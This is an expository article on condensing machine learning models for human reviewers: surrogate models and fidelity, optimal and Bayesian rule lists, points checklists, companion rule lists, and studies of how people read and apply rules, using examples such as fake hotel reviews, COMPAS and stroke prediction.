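# Rule Lists, Heatmaps and Tutorials for People Who Review Machine Learning Models

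## What it means to condense a model for a human reviewer

A machine learning model is a program that computes its outputs from numbers fitted to past examples. A large model has far more of these numbers than anyone could read. People still have to work with such models, and are sometimes responsible for what the models do, so researchers condense them. Researchers may reduce a model to a short list of rules, colour the parts of an image or text that most affected its output, select a few worked examples, or summarise a strategy in a one-line tip.

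Fake hotel reviews make a convenient case because people are bad at spotting them and fairly simple models have been good at it. For *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) took 400 genuine five-star TripAdvisor reviews of 20 Chicago hotels and paid 400 online workers a dollar each to invent reviews of the same hotels. Three students who read 160 of the reviews got between 53 and 62 percent right (guessing would give 50). A model that looked only at single words got 88.4 percent right on hotels that were not in its training data.

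That model is a classifier, a function that takes an input and returns one of a fixed set of labels, here "genuine" or "deceptive". It holds one weight for every word in its training reviews, which comes to thousands of weights. To judge a review, it turns the text into a list of numbers $x$ that records which words occur, multiplies each by the weight for that word, and adds up the results together with a constant $b$:

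$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{sign}(w \cdot x + b)$$

A total above zero means "genuine" and a total below zero means "deceptive". Each weight is easy to understand on its own, but the whole set is not, and nobody can do the sum in their head.

Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, used a later version of the collection, with 800 genuine and 800 invented reviews. Their word-weight model correctly classified 86.3 percent of the test reviews. They then worked out what to show a person who has to decide whether a review is genuine. One option was a page of six guidelines paraphrased from papers on the data. According to the guidelines, invented reviews focus on things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a vacation, and use more verbs and superlatives. Genuine ones are more concrete, especially about space, with words like "small" and "bathroom".

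Another option was to colour the ten most heavily weighted words in the review. In one enthusiastic review of a stay in Chicago, seven words are red, for deceptive ("ask", "back", "be", "chicago", "i", "my", "will"), and three are green, for genuine ("on", "that", "very"). Darker shades mean heavier weights. Lai and colleagues also built a short tutorial of ten worked examples, in which the person reads a review, guesses, and then sees the true answer, the model's answer and the coloured words.

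The guidelines describe tendencies, so they do not settle how to classify a review that mentions both a husband and a small bathroom. A rule list does, because it is an ordered series of if-then rules in which the first rule that matches a case decides it. A made-up rule list for hotel reviews might be: if the review mentions a husband, call it fake; otherwise, if it mentions the bathroom, call it genuine; otherwise, call it fake.

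### Readable models and readable copies

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses the term "black box" for a model that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. A company could publish a secret formula, but publishing every number in a deep neural network would explain very little.

Some models are simple enough to read directly. In Rudin's example, US judges consult COMPAS, a proprietary score computed from more than 130 factors, to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. A list of three rules that uses only age and number of past crimes predicts rearrest about as accurately.

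Comprehensibility is one part of what makes a model readable. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) defines one model as more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases. The paper separates this from whether the model fits what the reader already knows and whether it serves the reader's purpose. A model on which the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered days is very easy to apply, but it fits nothing anyone knows about weather. The hotel-review model has the opposite problem because, although its formula fits on one line, a person would have to look up a weight for every word to apply it.

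When a model is a black box, researchers can train a surrogate, a simple model that copies its outputs and that people can read in its place. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists decision trees (flowcharts of questions about the input), rule lists and linear models with few weights as typical forms. The idea goes back at least to TREPAN, a 1995 method for extracting a decision tree from a neural network.

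A surrogate learns from the black box's outputs and not from the true answers. Researchers therefore judge it by fidelity, the share of cases on which the surrogate $g$ gives the same output as the model $h$:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\,g(x_i) = h(x_i)\,]$$

The bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. If the true answer replaces $h(x_i)$, the same formula gives the surrogate's accuracy, as *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) points out. In *ReasonX* (2026), a decision tree three questions deep matched a much larger model on 92.1 percent of held-out cases. A deeper tree would have matched more of them, but its rules would have been more complex.

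Rudin objects that a surrogate agreeing with the original model on 90 percent of cases misrepresents it on the other 10 percent, and the reader cannot tell which cases those are. Fidelity, the rate of agreement, also does not determine how accurate the surrogate is. Suppose a model is right on 86 percent of cases and a surrogate agrees with it on 92 percent. With two labels, the surrogate's accuracy could be anywhere from 78 percent, if every disagreement falls on a case the model got right, to 94 percent, if every disagreement falls on a case it got wrong. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found that some surrogates for neural networks that predict quantities tracked their network closely but predicted worse than a plain linear model trained directly on the data.

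A surrogate can match all of a model's outputs and still reach them in a different way. In Rudin's datasets, age and criminal history correlate with race, so a surrogate could use race to reproduce the predictions of a rearrest model that never uses it. A reviewer who trusted that surrogate would wrongly conclude that the model uses race. Rudin argues that the news organisation ProPublica made this kind of mistake about COMPAS by relying on a linear model of its scores.

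For some families of model, researchers can produce a condensed version whose outputs match the original's exactly. Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 how to compile any forest of decision trees into a single tree with identical outputs, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* recounts. The single tree may still be too long to read.

Summaries also differ in how much of the model they cover. A global surrogate is meant to match the model everywhere, while a local surrogate, as *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) defines it, is valid only near one prediction. Matching a small neighbourhood is easier, but the result is no guide to cases further away. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) notes that a global surrogate can smooth over regions where the model behaves differently. Fürnkranz and colleagues observe that rules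 can explain both the model and a single case, since the full set describes the model and the rule that fires explains the case. Coloured words explain one prediction, but in a word-weight model "chicago" carries the same weight in every review, so a patient reader could slowly piece together the whole model.

### Three jobs for a reviewer

A moderator who removes fake reviews wants to decide cases better. If the moderator can also see the model's verdict, they need the separate skill of knowing when to rely on it and when to overrule it. An engineer or auditor looks for faults in the model, such as a verdict that depends on the name of a city.

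Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, describe these jobs formally. Let $f(x)$ be the true answer for a case and $h(x)$ the model's answer, and let $z(x)$ equal 1 where the two differ and 0 elsewhere. A person decides better when their own answers move closer to $f$. To rely on the model well, they have to anticipate $z$. To find faults, a reviewer starts from $h$ and compares it with the truth or with what the law allows. Chen and colleagues examined 32 papers with human experiments and knew of no behavioural measure of understanding that did not relate to one of these functions. The usual test of how well a person understands $h$ is forward simulation, in which they predict what the model will output for a given case.

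A summary can help with one task and not another. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates this with four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment sale prices with the help of a model. In the main comparisons, everyone saw the same predictions, but the experiments varied whether the screen showed the model's formula and whether the model used two features of the apartment or eight.

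A reviewer who can predict a model's output well cannot necessarily catch its mistakes. People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at forward simulation, but they did not follow the model's predictions more closely than people who had the eight-feature black box. Following the model more closely would have improved their estimates, because it was more accurate than they were. The model priced a few apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms far too high, and people who could see a formula corrected these prices less. This difference nearly disappeared when the researchers added a note pointing out the odd layout, which suggests that the formula had distracted people from the apartment. The participants were laypeople recruited online, and professional valuers might have noticed the bathrooms without the note.

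### Models that emulate and models that discover

Whether a summary can teach people to make better decisions depends a good deal on where the model's labels came from. Lai and colleagues distinguish models that emulate human judgement from models that discover patterns people do not know. In object recognition, people decide which photographs show a husky, and the model learns to reproduce their judgement. In bail decisions, the label records whether the defendant went on to commit a crime, and in the hotel collection it records whether the writer was describing a real stay. Because these labels don't depend on a reviewer's opinion, a model trained on them can pick up regularities that people have missed.

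Someone who already recognises huskies has nothing to learn about huskies from a summary of a husky classifier, though the summary may help them debug the classifier by showing where it goes wrong. When a model discovers patterns people don't already know, its summary can teach them something new, such as the weight on "chicago". Lai and colleagues suggest that people who imagine a hotel stay tend to name the city, while real guests name specific places. They treat the distinction between emulating people and discovering new patterns as a continuum, since a novice can learn a lot from a model that emulates specialists.

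The word "Chicago" also shows how a discovery can mislead. Every review in the collection is of a Chicago hotel, but in a review of a New York hotel, "Chicago" may just be a point of comparison. Someone who has learned why the city's name is suspicious, rather than just memorised the word, has an idea to try out elsewhere.

Chen and colleagues prove that if a person can already see the model's prediction, an explanation computed from the model alone adds no information about the truth, or about the model's errors, unless the person has some knowledge of the task. They illustrate this with an alien who sorts texts by topic without understanding human language. Highlighting "basketball" helps the alien guess that the model will answer "sports", but doesn't help it judge whether that answer is correct. A human reader understands the text, and so can at least question whether a highlighted city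 name should affect the topic.

The proof concerns a single case in which the person can see the model's prediction. But people who will later work without the model can benefit from simply imitating it. Someone who learned to copy the hotel-review model perfectly would be right 86.3 percent of the time, far more often than the students were in 2011.

Condensing a model helps reviewers only if the model outperforms them. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), people told real product reviews from machine-written fakes with 50.8 percent accuracy, and language models did no better. A classifier that performs at chance has no useful pattern to summarize, so the hotel-review findings apply to the older, human-written kind of fake.

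### Cognitive load, and when to impose it

*From Cognitive Load Theory to Collaborative Cognitive Load Theory* defines cognitive load as the total working memory that a task requires. Working memory holds what a person is thinking about at the moment. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* puts its capacity at about four chunks, revised down from an earlier estimate of seven, and its duration at 15 to 20 seconds without rehearsal. A chunk is whatever the person can treat as a single item. The six hotel guidelines already exceed four, and in an interview study by Lai and colleagues, all four participants said there were too many to remember. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) applies the same constraint to a simulated user, limiting how much of an explanation it can recall.

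Psychologists distinguish intrinsic cognitive load, which comes from the material and grows with the number of elements a person must consider together, from extraneous load, which comes from poor presentation. A better layout can reduce extraneous load, but a rule with five interacting conditions stays hard until the reader has learned it or the designer drops some conditions. Dropping conditions usually makes the rule less faithful to the model. Naming a recurring group of conditions partly helps. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) notes that this shortens the text but gives the reader one more idea to process.

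In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), 213 people reported less mental demand with explanations than without, and the three formats tested did not differ significantly. Length and relevance seem to matter more than format. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a paper on breast cancer care, favours concise explanations and warns that overly detailed ones take extra effort to process.

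Designers can also choose when people do the work of understanding a model. Real-time assistance appears while a person decides a case. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2019) vary this assistance from no help, through highlighted words, to the model's prediction with a statement of its accuracy. People in their study decided more accurately with more assistance, but their decisions were also less their own. A tutorial trains people before they start deciding, and one that teaches when to rely on a model and when to ignore it is called onboarding.

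Tutorials compare better with highlights when the work is long, because a reviewer takes a tutorial once, while highlights put up to ten coloured words in every review. In the fullest tutorial that Lai and colleagues built, participants saw the guidelines for 15 seconds, went through ten examples with a wait of at least ten seconds on each answer, and saw the guidelines for another 15 seconds. That takes at least 130 seconds, not counting reading time. Participants then judged 20 reviews, so the tutorial added at least 6.5 seconds per review. Spread over 2,000 reviews, the 130-second minimum would add less than a tenth of a second to each.

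A tutorial reduces only part of the cognitive load, however. In *Rethinking pre-training*, Gorbunova, Kapuza and colleagues (2025) gave university students a glossary and concept maps before a set of problems, in an experiment with 136 participants. The preparation lowered extraneous load for everyone. It did not significantly lower intrinsic load among students who knew little beforehand, so novices, who most need the help, may still find the patterns hard to handle. Reviewers also have to remember what the tutorial taught them. Participants in the hotel-review interviews wanted to be able to consult the guidelines while they worked, and in a later experiment Lai and colleagues let some people open them during the task.

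## How a model is turned into a short list of rules

Researchers produce short rule lists in two ways. They can learn a list directly from past cases with known answers, so that the list itself is the model. Or they can train a list as a surrogate that reproduces the outputs of an existing black box. The same algorithm can often do both if researchers change the labels it learns from.

### Reading a list from the top

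The short list that predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS came from an algorithm named CORELS, for Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, ran it on records of 6,907 people from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts whether someone will face a new criminal charge within two years:

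1. If the person is male and 18 to 20 years old, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

The last line is the default, which applies to anyone who matches none of the three rules. A 22-year-old man with five prior offences is too old for the first rule. He is the right age for the second but has too many offences. He matches the third, so the prediction is yes. If he had only one prior offence, he would match none of the rules, and the prediction would be no.

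Every rule after the first carries an unwritten "and none of the above". If $p_k(x)$ means that case $x$ meets the condition of rule $k$, then rule $k$ decides the case only when

$$\neg p_1(x) \wedge \dots \wedge \neg p_{k-1}(x) \wedge p_k(x)$$

The order of the rules hardly matters in the rearrest list, because all three rules predict yes and reordering them would not change any prediction. It matters a great deal in other lists, such as the one for survival on the Titanic in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* (Letham, Rudin and colleagues, 2015). That list assigns adult men a 21 percent chance of survival, then third-class passengers 44 percent, then first-class passengers 96 percent, and everyone else 88 percent. The 44 percent applies only to women and children in third class, because the first rule already covers adult men. For the same reason, an adult man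 in first class gets 21 percent rather than 96.

### Finding candidate conditions

To learn a rule list, an algorithm needs each case described by yes-or-no features. Letham and colleagues wanted to predict strokes among 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. They made one feature for each of 4,146 drugs and medical conditions, and split age into features at 50, 60, 70 and 80.

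The next step combines features into candidate conditions such as "diabetes and heart disease". The drugs and medical conditions alone would give more than eight million pairs. Researchers reduce this number with frequent itemset mining, which finds every combination that is common enough in the data and has few enough features. Letham and colleagues kept combinations of at most two features that occurred in at least 10 percent of patients, which left about 2,200 candidates. This cutoff excludes a diagnosis that affects one patient in a hundred, however strongly it predicts a stroke.

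CORELS gives each rule the majority label among the training cases that the rule decides, so learning a list only requires choosing conditions and ordering them. There are still a great many possible lists. The rearrest data produced about 122 candidate conditions, enough for 1.8 million different three-rule lists. With 1,000 candidates and up to ten rules, there are about $10^{30}$ possible lists.

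Older, greedy algorithms avoid this search by repeatedly adding whichever condition looks best at the moment, without going back to check whether a different start would have been better. Rudin notes that such methods might use 200 conditions where five would be as accurate. Letham and colleagues demonstrated the problem on finished games of tic-tac-toe, in which X can win along eight lines. Their own method found all eight and classified every held-out board correctly. Two greedy tree-building algorithms, C5.0 and CART, classified 94 and 90 percent correctly.

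### Bayesian rule lists

The method of Letham and colleagues, Bayesian Rule Lists, scores a list by how probable it is given the data. For an ordered list of conditions $d$,

$$p(d \mid \text{data}) \propto p(\text{labels} \mid d)\, p(d)$$

The second factor, the prior, is a probability that the list has before the algorithm looks at any labels. This is where the preference for short lists comes in. The prior treats the number of rules $m$ as a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, and the number of parts $c$ in each condition as a draw from another with mean $\eta$:

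$$p(m) \propto \frac{\mu^m}{m!}, \qquad p(c) \propto \frac{\eta^{c}}{c!}$$

A designer who wants about three rules with one part each sets $\mu = 3$ and $\eta = 1$, as Letham and colleagues did in their work on strokes. Each extra rule also multiplies the number of possible lists by hundreds or thousands, so any particular long list receives only a tiny share of the prior.

The first factor, the likelihood, measures how cleanly the rules sort the cases. With two labels and the settings in the paper, a rule that decides $N_1$ patients who had a stroke and $N_0$ who did not contributes

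$$\frac{N_1!\,N_0!}{(N_1+N_0+1)!}$$

If a rule decides the prediction for ten patients who all had the same outcome, the model gives those outcomes a probability of 1/11. If the ten are evenly split, the probability is 1/2,772. A rule that separates people well can therefore raise the probability enough to outweigh the prior's penalty for adding it.

The algorithm searches by randomly moving, adding or removing one rule at a time, then keeping or rejecting the new list according to its probability. After tens of thousands of steps, it has a large sample of plausible lists. Letham and colleagues print the most probable list among those in the sample of roughly average length. They avoid the most probable list overall because the prior tends to make it too short.

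One of the stroke lists reads as follows.

| Order | Condition | Risk of stroke within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paralysis of one side of the body, and over 60 | 58.9% |
| 2 | Cerebrovascular disorder (indicates an earlier stroke) | 47.8% |
| 3 | Transient ischaemic attack (a "mini-stroke") | 23.8% |
| 4 | Blocked or narrowed carotid artery, without infarction | 15.8% |
| 5 | Altered consciousness, and over 60 | 16.0% |
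| 6 | Aged 70 or younger | 4.6% |
| Default | Everyone else | 8.7% |

The designers had asked for about three rules and got six plus a default, so the data outweighed the prior. The table also shows that reading a rule out of order is risky. The second rule gives a 68-year-old who has had a stroke but is not paralysed a risk of 47.8 percent, but a doctor who skipped to the sixth rule would tell the same patient 4.6 percent.

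Letham and colleagues compared models by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who had a stroke than to a random patient who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5. The printed lists averaged 0.756, well above CART at 0.704 and a little below random forests, which combine many decision trees, at 0.774. Averaging the predictions of all the sampled lists raised the score to 0.775, but this version loses the advantage of a list because nobody can read thousands of them.

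### Proving that a list is the best one

A random search cannot show that it has found the best list. CORELS can, and it uses a simpler score. For a list $d$ with $K$ rules, not counting the default,

$$R(d) = \ell(d) + \lambda K$$

Here $\ell(d)$ is the share of training cases that the list gets wrong, $\lambda$ is a penalty for each rule, and a lower score is better. With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule improves the score only if it reduces the error by more than one percentage point.

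Suppose one list has three rules and a 14 percent error rate, and another has eight rules and a 12 percent error rate. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the short list scores $0.14 + 0.03 = 0.17$ and the long one $0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20$, so the short list wins even though it makes more mistakes. The long list would need an error rate below 9 percent to beat it. If the designer lowers $\lambda$ to 0.001, the scores become 0.143 and 0.128, and the long list wins. The two tie at $\lambda = 0.004$. The designer chooses $\lambda$ by judging how much accuracy to give up for a shorter list.

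Readers may not share that judgement. In nearly 3,000 judgements from 390 people, Fürnkranz and colleagues found no sign that people prefer shorter rules, and in two of the four subject areas people preferred longer ones. However, they asked how plausible people found the rules, not how easily people could apply them.

To prove that a list is optimal, CORELS has to eliminate lists without building them. It does this with a lower bound. Any list that begins with a given set of $K$ rules makes all the mistakes those rules make, and pays for at least $K$ rules. Its score therefore cannot be lower than

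$$b = \ell_p + \lambda K$$

where $\ell_p$ is the share of all cases that the opening rules get wrong. Say the best list so far scores 0.17, with $\lambda = 0.01$. If two opening rules already misclassify 16 percent of cases, every list that starts with them scores at least 0.18, and CORELS discards all of those lists in one step. If the two rules misclassify 14.5 percent, the bound is only 0.165. But a third rule would raise it to at least 0.175, so CORELS can still discard everything longer.

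Other bounds shrink the search further. The penalty alone cannot exceed the best score so far, so a score of 0.17 limits the list to 17 rules. Each rule must also classify at least 1 percent of the cases correctly, because deleting a rule that classifies fewer would lower the penalty by 0.01 and raise the error rate by less than that. If two openings contain the same rules in a different order, CORELS keeps only the order that makes fewer mistakes. With 1,000 candidates and up to ten rules, this last step cuts the maximum number of openings to examine by a factor of about 360,000.

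Once CORELS has scored or discarded every possible list, the best list it has scored is optimal. On the data that Angelino and colleagues used, the algorithm generally found the best list within seconds and proved it was optimal within about ten minutes.

"Optimal" means only that the list has the lowest score on the training data, for one value of $\lambda$, among lists that use the mined candidates. For the rearrest data, candidates had at most two parts, so CORELS could not use a rule with three. The proof does not guarantee that the list will be accurate for new people.

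On held-out cases, the rearrest lists were right 66.5 percent of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 66.0 percent of the time. The difference is much smaller than the variation between test sets. Eight other algorithms, including random forests, did not do significantly better or worse. None of these models is very accurate, since always predicting no new charge would be right for 54 percent of the people.

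The short list does make racial disparity easier to discuss. Both CORELS and COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white defendants. When Angelino and colleagues let CORELS use race, none of the optimal lists included it. But the rules use age and prior offences, and Black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had more recorded crimes, 4.4 on average against 2.6. Readers can see how the list produces the disparity and argue about whether its rules are acceptable, while outsiders could only guess how COMPAS produced its disparity.

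### Checklists that add up points

A points-based checklist is similar to a rule list. The user gives points for each item that applies, adds them up and compares the total with a threshold. Doctors use one called CHADS₂ to estimate stroke risk. It gives one point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure, an age of 75 or more, and diabetes, and two points for an earlier stroke or similar event.

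Weak signs can add up in a checklist. A 76-year-old with high blood pressure and diabetes scores three, more than a younger patient whose only risk factor is an earlier stroke. In a rule list, the first rule that matches the patient determines the prediction, and the rules below it are ignored.

Experts have usually chosen the items and points by hand, and this can go wrong. On Letham and colleagues' data, CHADS₂ had an AUC of 0.721, compared with 0.756 for their rule lists. An extended version of CHADS₂ with three more risk factors did worse, at 0.677. In the study that calibrated the extended version, patients with eight points had a lower estimated risk than those with seven.

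Researchers can also derive a checklist from a larger model. Angelino and colleagues describe one that Goel and colleagues published in 2016 to help New York police decide when to frisk someone for a weapon. Its designers started with a statistical model with 7,705 variables, reduced it to 98, and kept the three with the largest weights. They rounded those weights to whole numbers. A suspicious object counts for three points, a suspicious bulge for one, and the sights or sounds of criminal activity for one. An officer adds the points and frisks the person if the total reaches a threshold.

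Rounding makes the checklist easy to remember but leaves few settings to choose from. Angelino and colleagues tested the checklist on 325,800 police stops from 2008 to 2012. With a threshold of one, officers would have frisked people in more than 30 percent of these stops. Raising the threshold to two would have meant frisking far fewer people, but officers would have found less than a quarter of the weapons. Lists from CORELS offered options between these settings, finding at least 40 percent of the weapons with frisks in under 25 percent of stops. The comparison left out racial disparities, which the checklist's designers had also wanted to reduce.

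Rudin warns that rounding the weights of a finished model tends to make it less accurate. The RiskSLIM algorithm instead searches directly for the best whole-number points. One of its checklists uses five items to predict arrest within three years of release. People aged 18 to 24 at release gain a point, and people aged 40 or over lose one. A total of minus one corresponds to a risk of 11.9 percent, and a total of four to 95.3 percent.

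### Training the list on a model's outputs

To train a surrogate with CORELS, researchers swap the true labels for the black box's outputs. If $g$ is the rule list and $h$ the black box, the score becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\,g(x_i) \neq h(x_i)\,] + \lambda K$$

The first term is now one minus the fidelity, so the formula no longer uses the true answers. Researchers can therefore train a surrogate on cases whose true answers are unknown, but a good surrogate will also copy the black box's mistakes. If a model wrongly labels every patient over 80 as healthy, a faithful list will contain the rule "if over 80, then healthy". That rule would help an auditor find the mistake, but it would mislead a medical student.

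*Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju and Caruana, 2017) trained Bayesian rule lists and other kinds of rules in this way to imitate a neural network that diagnosed depression from the health records of about 33,000 people. The paper's own method needed about ten conditions per rule to agree with the network on 85 percent of cases, and the alternatives needed at least 20. Even ten conditions is far more than a person can hold in working memory. Shorter rules would have matched the network less often.

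A surrogate can have 90 percent fidelity and still reveal very little about the model. Suppose a model labels 100 out of 1,000 patients as depressed and the rest as healthy. A surrogate with no rules, only the default "healthy", agrees with the model on 900 patients and so has 90 percent fidelity, but it doesn't show how the model picks out the other 100. A fidelity figure is only informative when compared with the fidelity of always giving the model's most common output.

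The disagreements can also be concentrated in one place. Imagine a surrogate with three rules that decide 60, 30 and 10 percent of cases, and that agree with the model on 98, 90 and 42 percent of them. The overall fidelity is

$$0.60 \times 0.98 + 0.30 \times 0.90 + 0.10 \times 0.42 = 0.90$$

Someone whose case falls under the third rule would do better to assume the opposite of what it predicts. Designers can use the same data to calculate how often each rule agrees with the model, and printing that rate beside the rule would warn the reader. The rate would not show which individual cases the rule gets wrong, or whether the model uses the same features as the rule.

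Rudin argues that a readable surrogate will always differ somewhat from the black box, because if it matched perfectly, people could use it instead. She also suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" rather than explanations. These names would help readers of ordinary rule lists too, since they can easily mistake "if over 80, then healthy" for how the model reached its prediction.

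### Letting the reader choose the subject

A surrogate for the whole model may not describe how the model treats the patients a doctor cares about. *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) addresses this with a method called MUSE (Model Understanding through Subspace Explanations). MUSE produces outer rules that divide cases into groups and inner rules that describe what the model does within each group. A doctor who wants to know how a depression model treats smokers and people who exercise can select smoking and exercise, and MUSE will define the groups using only those two features.

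The algorithm starts from mined candidates, as the direct methods do, and learns from the black box's labels. It scores a set of rules on five quantities:

- how often a rule disagrees with the black box
- how many cases at least one rule covers
- how many cases fall under more than one rule
- how many conditions the rules contain in total
- how often the same feature appears in both an outer rule and its inner rules

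The designer chooses the weight of each quantity and sets hard limits on the number of rules, the number of groups and the length of a condition. The rules within a group have no order, so a reader does not have to remember the ones above. If two rules match the same case, MUSE uses the one that agrees with the black box more often. If no rule matches, it gives the black box's most common output among the uncovered cases.

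Lakkaraju and colleagues prove that their search reaches at least about a fifth of the best possible score, a much weaker guarantee than CORELS gives. The score rises with every condition, overlap and disagreement that a set of rules avoids, and an empty set avoids all of them. If the score's five weights are equal, an empty set gets more than a fifth of the maximum. The case for MUSE therefore rests on the measured fidelity of its rules and on tests with readers.

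### Companion rule lists

Another option is to keep the black box and put a rule list beside it. Pan, Wang and Hara (2020) call this a companion rule list in *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models*. When a case matches a rule, the user can accept the rule's prediction or ask for the black box's prediction, which is usually a bit more accurate but comes without a reason. The companion's designers judge its rules against the true answers, so it is not a surrogate. A user who accepts a rule's prediction knows exactly how it was made, so there is no fidelity gap.

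In one example, which predicts delinquency among young people from a survey, the first rule covers 83.7 percent of cases. Both the rule and the black box are right on 93.3 percent of those cases. The fourth rule covers 2.6 percent of cases and is right on 52.4 percent of them, while the black box is right on 71.4 percent. A user could rely on the first rule without losing accuracy and leave the harder cases to the black box. Using all four rules would lower overall accuracy by about one percentage point.

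The training procedure tries to make every such stopping point a good one. Let $T_m$ be the share of cases that the first $m$ rules cover. Let $A_m$ be the overall accuracy if those rules decide the cases they cover and the black box decides the rest. The algorithm looks for the list that maximises

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}(T_m - T_{m-1})\,\frac{A_{m-1} + A_m}{2} - \alpha M$$

The sum is the area under a curve that plots accuracy against the share of cases decided by rules, and $\alpha$ is a penalty per rule, like $\lambda$ in CORELS. Pan and colleagues compared their companion lists with lists from CORELS and from a faster version of Bayesian Rule Lists, both trained without using the black box. With random forests as the black box, the companion lists had the largest area on seven of eight datasets. The gains were small, at most 0.024 over CORELS.

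Pan and colleagues also surveyed 154 people to find out how much accuracy they would give up for a readable rule, discarding ten responses that failed validation questions. Most participants were students of computer science or business. Each answered 12 questions about predictions of income, credit risk or reoffending. For each question, they saw a rule, the black box and the estimated accuracy of each, and chose which one they would use.

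About 80 percent of participants chose the rule when it was up to 4 percent less accurate than the black box in relative terms (for example, 76.8 percent accuracy instead of 80 percent). When the loss reached 5 percent, roughly another fifth of participants switched to the black box. At least 30 percent still chose the rule when it was 25 percent less accurate. Preferences differed so much that Pan and colleagues recommend leaving the choice to the user. But the participants' answers had no consequences, and a judge or loan officer who had to live with the extra mistakes might choose differently. The survey also did not measure whether choosing for themselves led people to better decisions.

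### Should a readable model replace the black box?

Rudin, who helped to develop both CORELS and Bayesian Rule Lists, thinks that designers of high-stakes systems should first try to build a readable model, rather than begin with a black box and then explain it. Her central claim is that the readable model is often just as accurate. When the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or number of prior offences, simple and complex models tend to perform about equally well after proper data preparation.

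A readable model can end up more accurate, because people notice what is wrong with it. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent. The team made much larger gains by reading the results, finding errors in the data and starting again.

She also argues that a three-rule list would let judges see what the model leaves out. COMPAS does not take the seriousness of the current crime into account, so judges have to consider it themselves, and some may not know this. Her other arguments include that long questionnaires make typing errors more likely. If each of 130 answers has a 1 percent chance of containing one, about 73 percent of questionnaires will contain at least one error, compared with 3 percent for a model with three inputs. Adding a surrogate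 to a black box also gives engineers two models to debug.

COMPAS is an imperfect example for the argument against complexity. Rudin notes that, according to its documentation, people could probably read the model if its owner published it. It did no better than a three-rule list, which shows that secrecy and a long questionnaire added no accuracy. Random forests and other complicated models did no better than CORELS on the same data, which is better evidence against complexity.

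The usual reply is that simple models lose accuracy on many tasks. In *Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) accept Rudin's concerns about explanations but write that interpretable models "still fail often" against black boxes. On the stroke data, the lists had a slightly lower AUC than random forests (0.756 compared with 0.774). Letham and colleagues consider the difference insubstantial, but it might matter to a hospital that screens many thousands of patients.

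Larger losses are likely when no single feature means much. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but she argues that designers can make image models readable in some ways. The fake hotel reviews are similarly difficult because the word-weight model combines small pieces of evidence from thousands of words, and a list of three or four rules can check only a handful of them. Rudin's argument also requires a readable model that can do the same job, and none exists for large language models, which write open-ended text.

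Wang and colleagues combine a readable model, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, with a black-box correction that accounts for how features interact. In their illustration, a model predicts an income of $150,000, of which $40,000 comes from having a doctorate, $80,000 from a computer science degree, $20,000 from working in California, and $10,000 from the black box. Training penalises the correction to keep it small. Every prediction is partly readable, unlike in a companion rule list, which gives each case entirely to either the rules or the black box. This works well when the correction is small, but in some cases the correction could change the decision.

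Rudin proposes two rules for regulators. Under the stricter one, nobody could deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model existed. Under the milder one, organisations that introduce a black box would have to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. She concedes that readable models take more computing and expertise to build, and that companies which sell predictions would lose money. The milder rule would at least force these companies to try building readable models, and buyers could see how much accuracy they gain by using a model they cannot read.

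## How well people read, remember and check rules

A short list of rules helps a reviewer only if the reviewer can work through it correctly. Researchers usually test this by forward simulation. *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) uses forward simulation to compare rules with weights, and also tests what people remember after the explanation is removed.

The researchers trained one small neural network to classify wines as high or low quality, and another to classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous. Each network used six features, such as a wine's alcohol content or a mushroom's width. They made two surrogates for each network, a decision tree and a linear model, and recruited 340 people online to predict the networks' outputs. One group worked with the tree's rules and another with the linear model's weights. A third group saw one or the other, at random, on each case. Everyone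 made 40 predictions and learned the network's answer after each one. They saw the explanation for only some of the cases.

With the rules in view, people correctly predicted the mushroom network's output 78.7 percent of the time and the wine network's 74.8 percent of the time. Both figures fell to 63.9 percent when the rules were hidden, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Someone who followed the surrogate trees perfectly would have scored 90 percent, because the researchers chose cases so that each tree agreed with its network nine times in ten.

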